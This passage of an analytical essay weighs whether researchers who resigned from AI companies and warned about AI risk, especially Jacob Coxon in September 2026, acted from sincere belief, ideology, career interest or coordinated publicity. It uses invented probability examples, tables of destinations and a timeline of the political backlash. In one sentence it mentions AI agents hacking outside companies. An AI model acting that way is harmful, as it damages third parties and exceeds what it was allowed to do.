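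Critics can fairly say that a person's earlier beliefs affect what they count as carelessness. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would find it scandalous for a safety team to get 2% of the company's chips, while someone who thinks it is decades away may find that sensible, even though both can agree on the figure. So it helps to separate the departing researchers' claims by how much each depends on the researcher's prior beliefs.

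| Claim | Depends mostly on | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| A 70% chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity (Kokotajlo) | Arguments anyone can read, and the weight he gives them | Better arguments; no company record would settle it |
| OpenAI will not behave responsibly near AGI (Kokotajlo) | Both his fears and what he saw | OpenAI's later conduct |
| OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" (Aschenbrenner) | Access, plus a judgement about which thieves to plan for | Security audits and records of break-ins |
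| The Superalignment team never got its promised computing power | Access | Quarterly allocation records |
| Microsoft released an early ChatGPT in India before finishing a safety review | Access | The review's paperwork |

In the earlier worked example, a committed employee's general warning raised a listener's belief only from 30% to 39%. Suppose instead that the employee says the company broke a particular promise. To use invented numbers again, say such employees would report this 60% of the time if it happened and make it up 2% of the time if it didn't. A listener who starts out 30% confident that the company broke the promise should end up about 93% confident.

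Ideology could raise the 2% chance that a researcher invented the claim. Torres asks what people who believe that trillions of future lives are at stake would refuse to do, and a few of them might think a lie justified. If the chance of invention were 20%, the listener should be only about 56% confident that the claim is true. But most of the specific claims that reporters pursued have held up, including those about the computing shortage and the release in India.

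### The same conclusion without the movement

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He did not come from effective altruism. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but said he no longer did. He was impressed in part by a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny. Hinton said Google had acted responsibly, so he is not a departing researcher in the sense used here, but he is a clear example of someone who became afraid after seeing what the systems could do.

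Gebru's view is also useful evidence because she despises effective altruism. She thinks the talk of extinction is harmful, yet she agrees with Leike and Kokotajlo that AI companies release systems without taking enough care. Curi and Caputo note that by September 2026 Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all called for slower development, after AI agents hacked outside companies. Altman is hardly acting for effective altruism, since his supporters blamed it for his firing, but all three men have commercial reasons to want their competitors to slow down.

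People who share an outlook may have got it from the same evidence. Nearly all lung doctors advise against smoking, and nobody takes this as a sign that their profession is a cult. People who believe in AI risk can make the same argument, but only about beliefs they formed after seeing the evidence. In a 2023 conversation with Torres, Gebru recalled hearing, more than ten years earlier, that a speaker at an effective altruism conference had called AI the most important thing to work on. That conviction predated OpenAI and came from arguments about the future, so critics may reasonably give it no more weight than those arguments deserve. But nobody could have come to OpenAI already believing that it would fall short on its promise of 20% of its computing power, because it made that promise only in July 2023.

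## Were they preparing rival companies or new careers?

It is easier to establish where the departing researchers went next than what they believed, and some did become rich or famous. Critics have made three charges on this basis. The first is that the person was about to found or join a competitor. The second is that the warning built a public career or attracted funding. The third, aimed at the companies, is that talk of catastrophe advertises their products or helps them win rules that burden smaller firms.

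Hardly anyone has publicly accused a named researcher of issuing a warning to set up a rival. Journalists more often mention the warning and the new job together and leave readers to connect them. Altman came close to a direct accusation in a private meeting in early 2020. According to the Wall Street Journal account in To Vima, he accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of conspiring against him and urging staff to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, but when Daniela called her in, the executive said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it.

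Even this complaint was about office politics, and it came months before a group gathered around Dario to start a company. When he left that December, OpenAI wished "him and his co-founders" all the best in an announcement that Kokotajlo (2020) shared in the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*.

Critics usually make the charge about careers and funding against a whole field, as in Andreessen's line about people "paid to be doomers" and Sacks's complaint about billionaires' money.

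Critics have directed the charge of advertising and regulatory capture at specific companies and people. In October 2023 Andrew Ng said that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of AI. Two years later, Sacks attacked Anthropic and added that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch). Of these targets, only Amodei had left an AI company and criticised its handling of safety.

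### Where they went

The table below lists thirteen people. Eleven come from the earlier table of departures. The other two, Rosie Campbell and Todor Markov, criticised OpenAI after leaving it in 2024. The table omits people who left in autumn 2026 because they have had too little time to settle into new work.

| Group | Person | Left | Destination | Money raised or latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
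| Founded a commercial rival | Dario Amodei | OpenAI, December 2020 | Anthropic, chief executive | Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November 2026 |
| | Daniela Amodei | OpenAI, late 2020 | Anthropic, president | As above |
| | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, founded June 2024 | $7 billion raised by August 2026 |
| Joined a competitor | Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic | Took up alignment research there the same month |
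| | Todor Markov | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic | Working there by 2025 |
| Founded an investment fund | Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, April 2024 | Situational Awareness, a hedge fund | Lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Nonprofit, policy, writing or academic work | Timnit Gebru | Google, December 2020 | DAIR, a research institute founded in 2021 | $3.7 million at its launch |
| | William Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | Public advocacy | Attacked OpenAI's opposition to a California AI bill in August 2024 |
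| | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit | Published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 |
| | Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies | $7.5 million by January 2026 |
| | Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, late 2024 | Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems | Managing director in 2025 |
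| | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | A plan to study poetry | No new post announced when he left |
| | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Economics and poetry | Junior fellow at Harvard when she resigned |

Five of the 13 founded or joined a commercial rival, one started a fund, and seven went into nonprofit, policy, academic or literary work. These proportions depend heavily on how departures are counted. Nearly a dozen other employees left OpenAI with the Amodeis. If there were eleven of them and each were included, 16 of 24 people would have gone to a rival. If the founding of Anthropic is counted as one decision, the figure is 4 of 12.

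The sample also over-represents well-known cases. People take a new interest in a researcher's old resignation when that researcher founds a company worth billions, while one who returns to a university may never appear in a newspaper. So the table can show that the people who warned did not all go on to the same kind of career, but not how often they end up at a competitor.

The table also omits people who left without criticising anyone. Meyer noted that one of them, John Schulman, went from OpenAI to Anthropic in the same year as Leike. Leike had said that safety took second place to products, whereas Schulman said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. Since Anthropic hired them both, Leike evidently didn't need to attack OpenAI to get a job there, although the attack may well have pleased his new employer.

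### What they gained and gave up

Kokotajlo took the clearest financial risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms in April 2024. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined. He estimated that the $1.7 million stake he put at risk was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

He kept his equity in the end. After Vox revealed the exit terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced them and that he hadn't known about them, Getahun reported for Business Insider. Days later, Vox obtained documents showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. OpenAI then wrote to former employees to say they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed the terms.

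Kokotajlo's motive depends on what he expected in April, when he could have lost everything under the terms of the papers, even if he ultimately lost nothing. If he thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would carry out the threat, his expected loss from refusing was $850,000.

It is a good answer to the claim that he wanted money, but a weaker one to the claim that he wanted influence. *AI 2027*, which imagines superintelligence arriving within a few years, made him far better known than he had been at OpenAI. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. An ambitious person might give up $850,000 for that kind of attention, though Kokotajlo had no way of knowing in April 2024 that he would get it.

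Leaving also means giving up future pay. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reports that no technology start-up has ever paid its staff so much in stock. A few very large packages probably pull up the $1.5 million average, so a typical safety researcher may give up much less. Someone who moves to a nonprofit still loses most of this income, but someone who moves to Anthropic may lose none of it, and anyone who took Anthropic stock in 2024 has made a great deal of money. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his stock vested, about ten weeks before the company's listing.

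Aschenbrenner has the most obvious interest in persuading people. He published his paper on superintelligence two months after OpenAI fired him, and on the same website he disclosed that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) describes a letter in which he reported that the fund had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, which implies that it had more than quintupled investors' money in the first half of the year.

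Most of the fund's losses came in July, when its bets on AI stocks with borrowed money went wrong and it sold most of its public portfolio to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. By early August it was investing again, with a $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. The fund's gains and losses are weak evidence about Aschenbrenner's warning, because he could be right that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 and still lose everything on a badly timed loan.

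His fund gives him a reason to exaggerate how soon AI will become powerful, because that belief attracts investors and raises the price of AI companies. It gives him much less reason to say that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, because governments that took that claim seriously might slow down the companies he has invested in.

### Would an opportunist have acted differently?

A sincere person who concluded that AGI was coming and that their employer was careless with it might found a company that promises to be safer. An opportunist might do the same, since the promise would distinguish the new company from its competitors. The founding alone is therefore poor evidence of motive. The founders' statements from before they had a company to promote are more useful, as are their later decisions when caution would hurt the business.

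Dario Amodei's doubts about OpenAI began well before he left. In 2017 Greg Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a memo contrasting companies that try to improve the world by selling products with "public-good" companies that study the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo is limited evidence that he believed this, because he was already planning a company and the memo could have served as a pitch for it.

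The same account also contains much that his opponents could cite. Amodei was angry in 2018 that Brockman and Altman had left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. A year later he secured a promotion and a promise of as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever received. When Altman came to his house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. He may have wanted this authority to protect safety work, but someone who simply wanted power would have asked for the same things.

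It is less plausible that Amodei left to get rich. OpenAI had no popular chatbot in 2020, and few people would have predicted that a breakaway laboratory would be worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). But Amodei had better reason than most to expect something like this, because his own team had measured how reliably models improved with scale.

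When Sutskever left OpenAI, he said publicly that he was confident it would build safe AGI. In this respect his behaviour fits the charge badly, because a founder who wanted to make a rival company look good would have criticised OpenAI. His harshest statements about Altman came in private memos and, years later, in court testimony.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month after leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024 and were discussing a valuation of more than $30 billion five months later. The founders said at the start that they would build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. SSI has partly kept that promise. It still had no product or revenue in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests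 in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*), and Sutskever had turned down Meta's attempt to buy it the year before.

SSI is now growing fast, though. It has raised $7 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that a product might be close. Nvidia (2026) announced an investment and access to new chips that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. SSI has nothing on sale, so outsiders have almost nothing to inspect and cannot yet tell whether it is more careful than OpenAI was.

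### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has been in business long enough for its founders' conduct to count as evidence. Many of its harshest critics share its fear of AI and argue that the founders sped up the race twice, first inside OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues argued for growing the models more gradually. He thought OpenAI should build the largest model quickly, hold back its release, and use the lead to make it safe.

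Anthropic's founders have since made a similar case for their company, that if someone is going to build dangerous AI, it is better for careful people to be at the front. But this argument can justify almost any amount of racing, as long as the competitors look worse. To show that it was more than an excuse, Anthropic would have to hold back when doing so would hurt the company.

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this commitment. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, argued that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped while its competitors raced ahead. He may be right, but competitors were racing in 2023 too, and outsiders should now put less trust in any promise that Anthropic can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient.

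Other evidence is more favourable. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from doing business with the Pentagon after a dispute over how the military uses AI, while OpenAI announced a deal to do classified work. A company that cared only about growth would probably have given way. The founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its officers have to disclose gifts of shares, so outsiders can check whether the Amodeis keep that pledge.

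Anthropic's later conduct is a poor guide to whether OpenAI was careless in 2020. If Anthropic became as reckless as the company its founders had left, the founders would be hypocrites, but their original complaint could still be accurate.

### Advertising and regulatory capture

Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* describes how Anthropic's reputation for caution has helped it win large business customers. People inside the company say the strategy is to present it as the "healthy alternative", and Amodei has compared its rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. When he criticises OpenAI today, he is also criticising a competitor.

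However, a bank that chooses Anthropic's model because it is less likely to leak data or invent figures has no particular reason to like the idea that the supplier's next model could kill everyone. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, found a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers listed in the company's prospectus. Investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, and lawyers tend to list everything, so the warning isn't good evidence of hype or of sincerity.

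Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and early backer of OpenAI, took Anthropic's side. Amodei rejected the charge and stressed how much he agreed with Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

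None of those replies settles whether the rules Anthropic supports hurt smaller companies, but the text of the rules is more helpful. Most of the duties in California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a typical start-up is exempt from them. Anthropic could still benefit if it already does what the law requires and an equally large rival does not. Sacks's claim that Anthropic is harming start-ups is therefore weak for this law, but the narrower claim that the law suits Anthropic better than its big competitors is quite plausible.

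OpenAI's conduct is harder to fit into a theory of regulatory capture. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have put stricter limits on the most powerful models. A company that had been spreading fear to get regulated should have welcomed the bill. Goldman reported that Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith". This is also a motive attribution, and it deserves the same treatment as those made against them, because OpenAI's objections could have been sound even if it raised them for selfish reasons.

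The people who allege regulatory capture have interests too, though they could still be right about Anthropic. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its models and had much to lose from rules on open release. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks made his career as a technology investor.

Brundage had complained that people dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype, and he hoped that leaving would free him from this kind of suspicion. He also said OpenAI had placed growing restrictions on what he could publish. But OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his new work, and he said he hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". Foundation money would not have satisfied everyone either, since Andreessen and Sacks both treat it as a reason to distrust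 the people who receive it.

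## How did claims about Jacob Coxon's motives spread in autumn 2026?

Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, critics had found foundation money in his past too. Others alleged that an organised movement had planned his warning, and later that a publicity firm had arranged his interviews. Most people who made or repeated these claims did so in public, so the claims can be traced almost day by day, from a thread on X to a memo that circulated in the White House.

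### The resignation

Coxon is a 27-year-old British mathematician. He won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied at Trinity College, Cambridge, and worked as a biostatistician before spending about three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026, the date given in PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Nolan dates the post to Monday, as does Ough's *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026), but the post's ID encodes a time just after 5 p.m. on Tuesday in California.

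Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

In interviews, Coxon was more restrained than the post might suggest. He told Time magazine that no single discovery had made him leave. He had concluded that AI was speeding up and that nobody had it under control. The Bhutanese republished the interview as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Gizmodo was baffled by the reaction, which was large enough to frighten the singer Sheryl Crow, and noted that Coxon had said he was revealing no secrets.

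Coxon volunteered that he hadn't seen a scandal at Anthropic, though someone who only wanted to damage the company would have had good reason to invent one. Because he didn't allege a scandal, little of his warning depends on trusting him. The main exception is his report of what the people building AI believe, and colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with it.

Coxon told Mills that he had worked at Anthropic for four months, while Goertzel found reports ranging from six weeks to four months. Four months fits better with Coxon's account of leaving two months before his stock would have vested, since vesting takes six months. Either way, he knew Anthropic much less well than OpenAI, which is a fair reason to put less weight on what he says about Anthropic's culture.

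Coxon also cited the stock in reply to people who suspected his post was advertising. After writing that it was no marketing stunt, he told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." That is true of Anthropic, but he still had shares in OpenAI. It is hard to say which way they would bias him, since fear of AI can impress investors and can also bring regulation.

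The date of Coxon's resignation fits poorly with the claim that he wanted money. Nolan reported that week that Anthropic hoped to list its shares as early as mid-October. If Coxon had waited until November, he would have owned some of those shares and could have resigned with even more reporters watching the company.

The post had more than 90 million views in under 24 hours, according to Time. Mills gave 115 million on 9 September, and Forlini (2026) more than 150 million the day after. By 25 September the count was 173 million, so most of those views came before the attacks on Coxon were properly under way. (X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read the whole thread.)

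Forlini complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do about it, but she did not object to his motives. Coxon did give Time a minimum demand, which was that the leading companies agree not to use their powerful internal models to speed up the development of the next ones.

### The scholarship and the fellowship

Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank that studies who funds nonprofits, reported that Coxon had received a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel, relying on the center's reading of the foundation's filings, put the award at $20,159 and said it came from a "long-term future scholarship" programme. But he called the exact figure "online gossip" because the records naming recipients no longer seemed to be public. American private foundations must list their grants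 in public annual tax returns, so the relevant return should settle the amount.

Even if the award is genuine, it is worth less than 1.5% of the $1.5 million in stock that OpenAI pays its average employee. It is implausible that anyone would give up Anthropic shares in 2026 to repay a scholarship from 2022.

The money is better evidence of what Coxon believed. People who accept money meant for improving the long-term future have usually thought about what might ruin it, so Coxon was probably worried about AI before he trained models for a living. But that should barely change how much a listener believes his warning. In the earlier worked example, which used invented numbers, learning that an unknown employee was committed lowered the listener's belief in the warning from 45% to 39%. By those numbers, even proof that Coxon was a "doomer" all along would lower the listener's belief by six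 percentage points.

The fellowship is a weaker link. Coxon held it in 2021 at Newspeak House, a self-described "college of political technology" in London. Goertzel connected the college to effective altruism because it had reportedly taken money from two of the movement's grant funds, but a fellow does not necessarily share the opinions of an institution's donors. The fellowship does suggest that Coxon was interested in politics before he was interested in pretraining, and perhaps that he had thought about how to reach the public.

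Goertzel mainly argued that the press had told the wrong story. He wrote that it portrayed a programmer who took a fresh look one day at what he was building and walked out in alarm, when in fact Coxon "was an EA before he was a hands-on AI researcher".

Coxon's own account falls somewhere between the two. When Time asked whether he regretted his work, he said "Definitely", and added that it takes time "to fully internalize emotionally" the chance that everything goes wrong. It sounds as if he had known the argument for years and had only recently begun to feel it. So Goertzel was right to reject the idea of a sudden conversion, but Coxon doesn't seem to have claimed he had one.

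Goertzel thinks Coxon followed the 80,000 Hours playbook, which fits Coxon less well because 80,000 Hours discourages pretraining jobs like his. Goertzel also has a stake in the issue, because he runs SingularityNET, which is trying to build AGI, and a general slowdown would presumably affect his work too.

Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, dismissed Coxon's thread as "sanctimonious doomer posting". Coxon told Time that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", since Altman and Dario Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. His published reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks only a fringe holds this belief, but it doesn't address the claims about money or the charge that he held the belief before he arrived.

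Coxon also spoke openly about his plans. He told Time he admired Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and hoped to do work "in that vein", explaining to the public what the coming years might look like. Goertzel took this as proof that the agenda was advocacy. It is advocacy, but that is what one would expect from someone who had sincerely concluded that AI might kill everyone.

### Was the publicity arranged?

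On 9 September, about 19 hours after Coxon's post, Thayer wrote on X that he saw "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to win support for Democrats who would regulate AI "into oblivion". According to Ough, Thayer based this claim on who had shared the post early, who funded them, and what was happening in Congress.

The early sharers were "AI doomers", and Thayer stressed that the first minutes matter most to X's algorithm. But people who fear AI follow each other, and they would have been first to share a post like this whether or not anyone had asked them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such early sharing was 95% likely if someone had coordinated it and 90% likely if nobody had. A listener who initially put the chance of coordination at 20% should then raise it to 21%.

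Thayer traced the sharers' money to Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving and to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets part of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. He pointed out that both men had invested in Anthropic. This makes his theory harder to believe, because investors in an AI company don't normally fund efforts to regulate AI out of existence. Other critics had a more plausible version, in which alarm leads to rules that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. But telling a hundred million people that Anthropic was gambling with their lives, weeks before it sold shares to the public, would be an odd first step in a plan to enrich the company.

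Thayer asked whether it wasn't "fortuitous" that Coxon had come forward so close to the most radical AI bill ever introduced, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. But Congress had been busy with AI all summer. On 23 July alone, two members of the House, one from each party, introduced bills on advanced AI. Almost any resignation that year would have fallen close to a bill.

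There is better evidence that Coxon planned his publicity. According to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, his post and an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal came out together. For that to happen, he or someone acting for him must have talked to the Journal beforehand. People commonly do this when they have an announcement to make, and they can do it without a movement behind them.

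On 24 September, the technology publication Pirate Wires posted *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), which cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source with "direct knowledge" added that DEY. had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Soares is one of the best-known "doomers" and runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded.

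Coxon had previously denied working with any outside organisation, answering "Not at all" on Fox News. Pirate Wires' post includes no response from him or from DEY.

Whether the denial was false depends on when DEY. started working for him. His post had 90 million views in a day, and he might well have hired the firm afterward to handle media requests. If he hired it after speaking to Fox News, he told the truth there. If it was already working for him, he misled the audience, and people would have reason to trust him less on other matters where they have only his word.

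The Soares booking is the most damaging detail because it implies that DEY. knew about the resignation in advance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a booking had a 50% chance of happening if an organised group planned the resignation and a 5% chance if not. A listener who initially thought there was a 20% chance of such a plan should raise that to about 71%, provided the booking really happened. But a single anonymous source is weak evidence for such an important claim. The booking could also have an innocent explanation. Coxon told Time that he had discussed his decision with "many" colleagues before leaving, so the news could easily have reached a publicist whose clients move in the same small circle. DEY.'s dated emails, or the contract if there is one, would show which explanation is right.

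Pirate Wires also deserves scrutiny, because its founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Its report may still be accurate, and its allegation against Coxon is the one most worth pursuing.

If DEY. did arrange everything, the warnings from Coxon and Soares should count as less than two independent ones. But the forecast would be no less likely to be right, and Anthropic and OpenAI also employ publicists.

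### From a thread to the White House

Elon Musk replied to Thayer within hours. He wrote that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid long before, and that Coxon was only the match. Musk owns an AI company that competes with both of Coxon's former employers. By the end of the month, he too had called for slower development.

On 10 September, Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, repeated doubts about Coxon's motives for readers of the conservative site Townhall, under a headline that said the story "Just Got a Lot More Complicated". The next day, the hosts of the podcast All-In, technology investors including David Sacks, spent much of the episode presenting the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign, according to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*.

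Donald Trump joined in on 14 September, when he telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at an All-In conference and put him on speaker. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, took the call as a sign that both men were rejecting "doomerism" more and more openly. Compton (2026), in *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*, reported for Fox Business that Trump called the fears a "hoax".

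He also said the efforts to slow AI were politically motivated or a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). The claim about China was new, since Thayer's thread had been about wealthy donors and Democrats, and none of the allegations against Coxon himself involved China.

Huang, who had as much to lose from a slowdown as anyone, was kinder. He acknowledged Coxon's courage, then argued that the panic presented people with a false choice. His objection was to the warning itself, and it would be equally strong or weak if a foundation had been paying Coxon.

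The Defense Department's technology office also posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" the same day, and the White House reposted it. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports the post alongside remarks by two senior officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, an under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous". The department had already fallen out with Anthropic over the military use of its models, so it had a reason to use the label before most people had heard of Coxon.

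Goertzel published his essay on 15 September. A day later, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Sacks had by then left his White House post, but he co-chaired the president's science council and could still speak to Trump directly.

The suspicion extended beyond Trump's allies. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, complained in terms of TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres's name for the ideology they see behind AI. The financial blog ZeroHedge also picked up the story.

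The memo that Curi and Caputo obtained targeted effective altruism instead. A political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House wrote it, and it began circulating there in the week of 24 September. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp refers to effective altruists who worry about whether shrimp can suffer.

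The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei as part of "The Anthropic knot", tying them to the movement through Daniela's husband. It also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, and it covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without connecting any of those topics directly to Dario Amodei. This material might embarrass the movement in front of conservative voters, but it has no bearing on whether anyone planned Coxon's resignation.

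By 9 November, an AFP report that eNCA ran as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) was calling the memo "a White House memo", which makes an outside adviser's draft sound like a government document. The report also quotes the phrases "wacky cult" from the New York Post and "The AI Doomsday Cartel" from the Daily Caller.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, responded in the AFP report that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith. He said that global health has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI has. Robinson is a party to the dispute, but a published list of grants would confirm or refute his claim about funding, though it would not show how much influence the AI funding has had.

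The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most ambitious version of these claims on 29 October. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists made a premeditated effort to win support for a slowdown, using Coxon's resignation, the Hugging Face break-in and an open letter that 1,300 AI company employees signed in July.

Wang looked into the two nonprofits that helped organise the letter. Page Hedley and Steven Adler lead one of them, Guidelight AI Standards. Hedley had been a director at a philanthropy that received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, and he had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016. Adler had worked at an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom Wang calls a "fellow effective altruist" but who is better known for promoting technological progress. Adler had also given money to a political committee that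 Anthropic indirectly helps to fund.

Hedley has real ties to the movement, though Adler's are slight. At most, these ties show that people from the movement helped with the letter. A group that campaigns for a slowdown would naturally cite a famous resignation even if it had no part in planning it. Wang's findings about the letter, even if all correct, don't show whether anyone arranged for Coxon to quit six weeks later.

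| Date (2026) | Source of the claim | The claim | What it added to the case against Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Parker Thayer | A publicity operation for Democrats | Evidence about early sharers and their funders |
| 9–10 September | Elon Musk | A "psy op" long in preparation | Repetition |
| 10 September | Townhall | A "more complicated" story | Repetition, to conservative readers |
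| 11 September | All-In hosts | An orchestrated "doomer" campaign | Repetition, to investors and Trump's circle |
| 14 September | Donald Trump | A hoax with political or Chinese motives | A new accusation without evidence |
| 14 September | Defense Department technology office | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | A slogan |
| 15 September | Ben Goertzel | A long-time "doomer" following a playbook | Newspeak House, and a figure for the scholarship |
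| 16 September | David Sacks | An "orchestrated" resignation | Repetition |
| 24 September | A Trump adviser's memo | Effective altruism built a "pipeline" | Nothing; it was aimed at the Amodeis |
| 24 September | Pirate Wires | DEY. was booking his interviews | Evidence from unnamed sources |
| 29 October | Stanford Review | Effective altruists exploited his resignation | Evidence about other people |

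On 11 September the All-In hosts called the reaction to Coxon's resignation orchestrated, and on 16 September Sacks used the same word for the resignation itself. The first report that directly supported any claim of outside help did not appear until 24 September. If Pirate Wires turns out to be right, the hosts and Sacks were also partly right, but for reasons they hadn't given.

### The counter-charge

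Tyler Johnston also thought the backlash looked organised. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on 25 September, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were largely responsible for it. He is not a neutral observer, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter conduct by AI companies, and the people he was writing about had been attacking similar organisations.

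Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking METR. He found that all nine were long-standing and that each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Amodei's essay in favour of pacing AI development, published around the same time, probably added to the attacks on METR.

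Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, All-In, and political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm, funds some of this political work.

Johnston's evidence has the same weakness as Thayer's. All kinds of posts about AI, including praise for Coxon, must have spiked after a post with more than 100 million views, so the spike would have happened even without a campaign. Johnston also searched for accounts that were pushing the attacks, so he was bound to find some. He needed a comparison, such as what share of all hostile posts came from people with industry ties, or whether those people posted first and others copied them.

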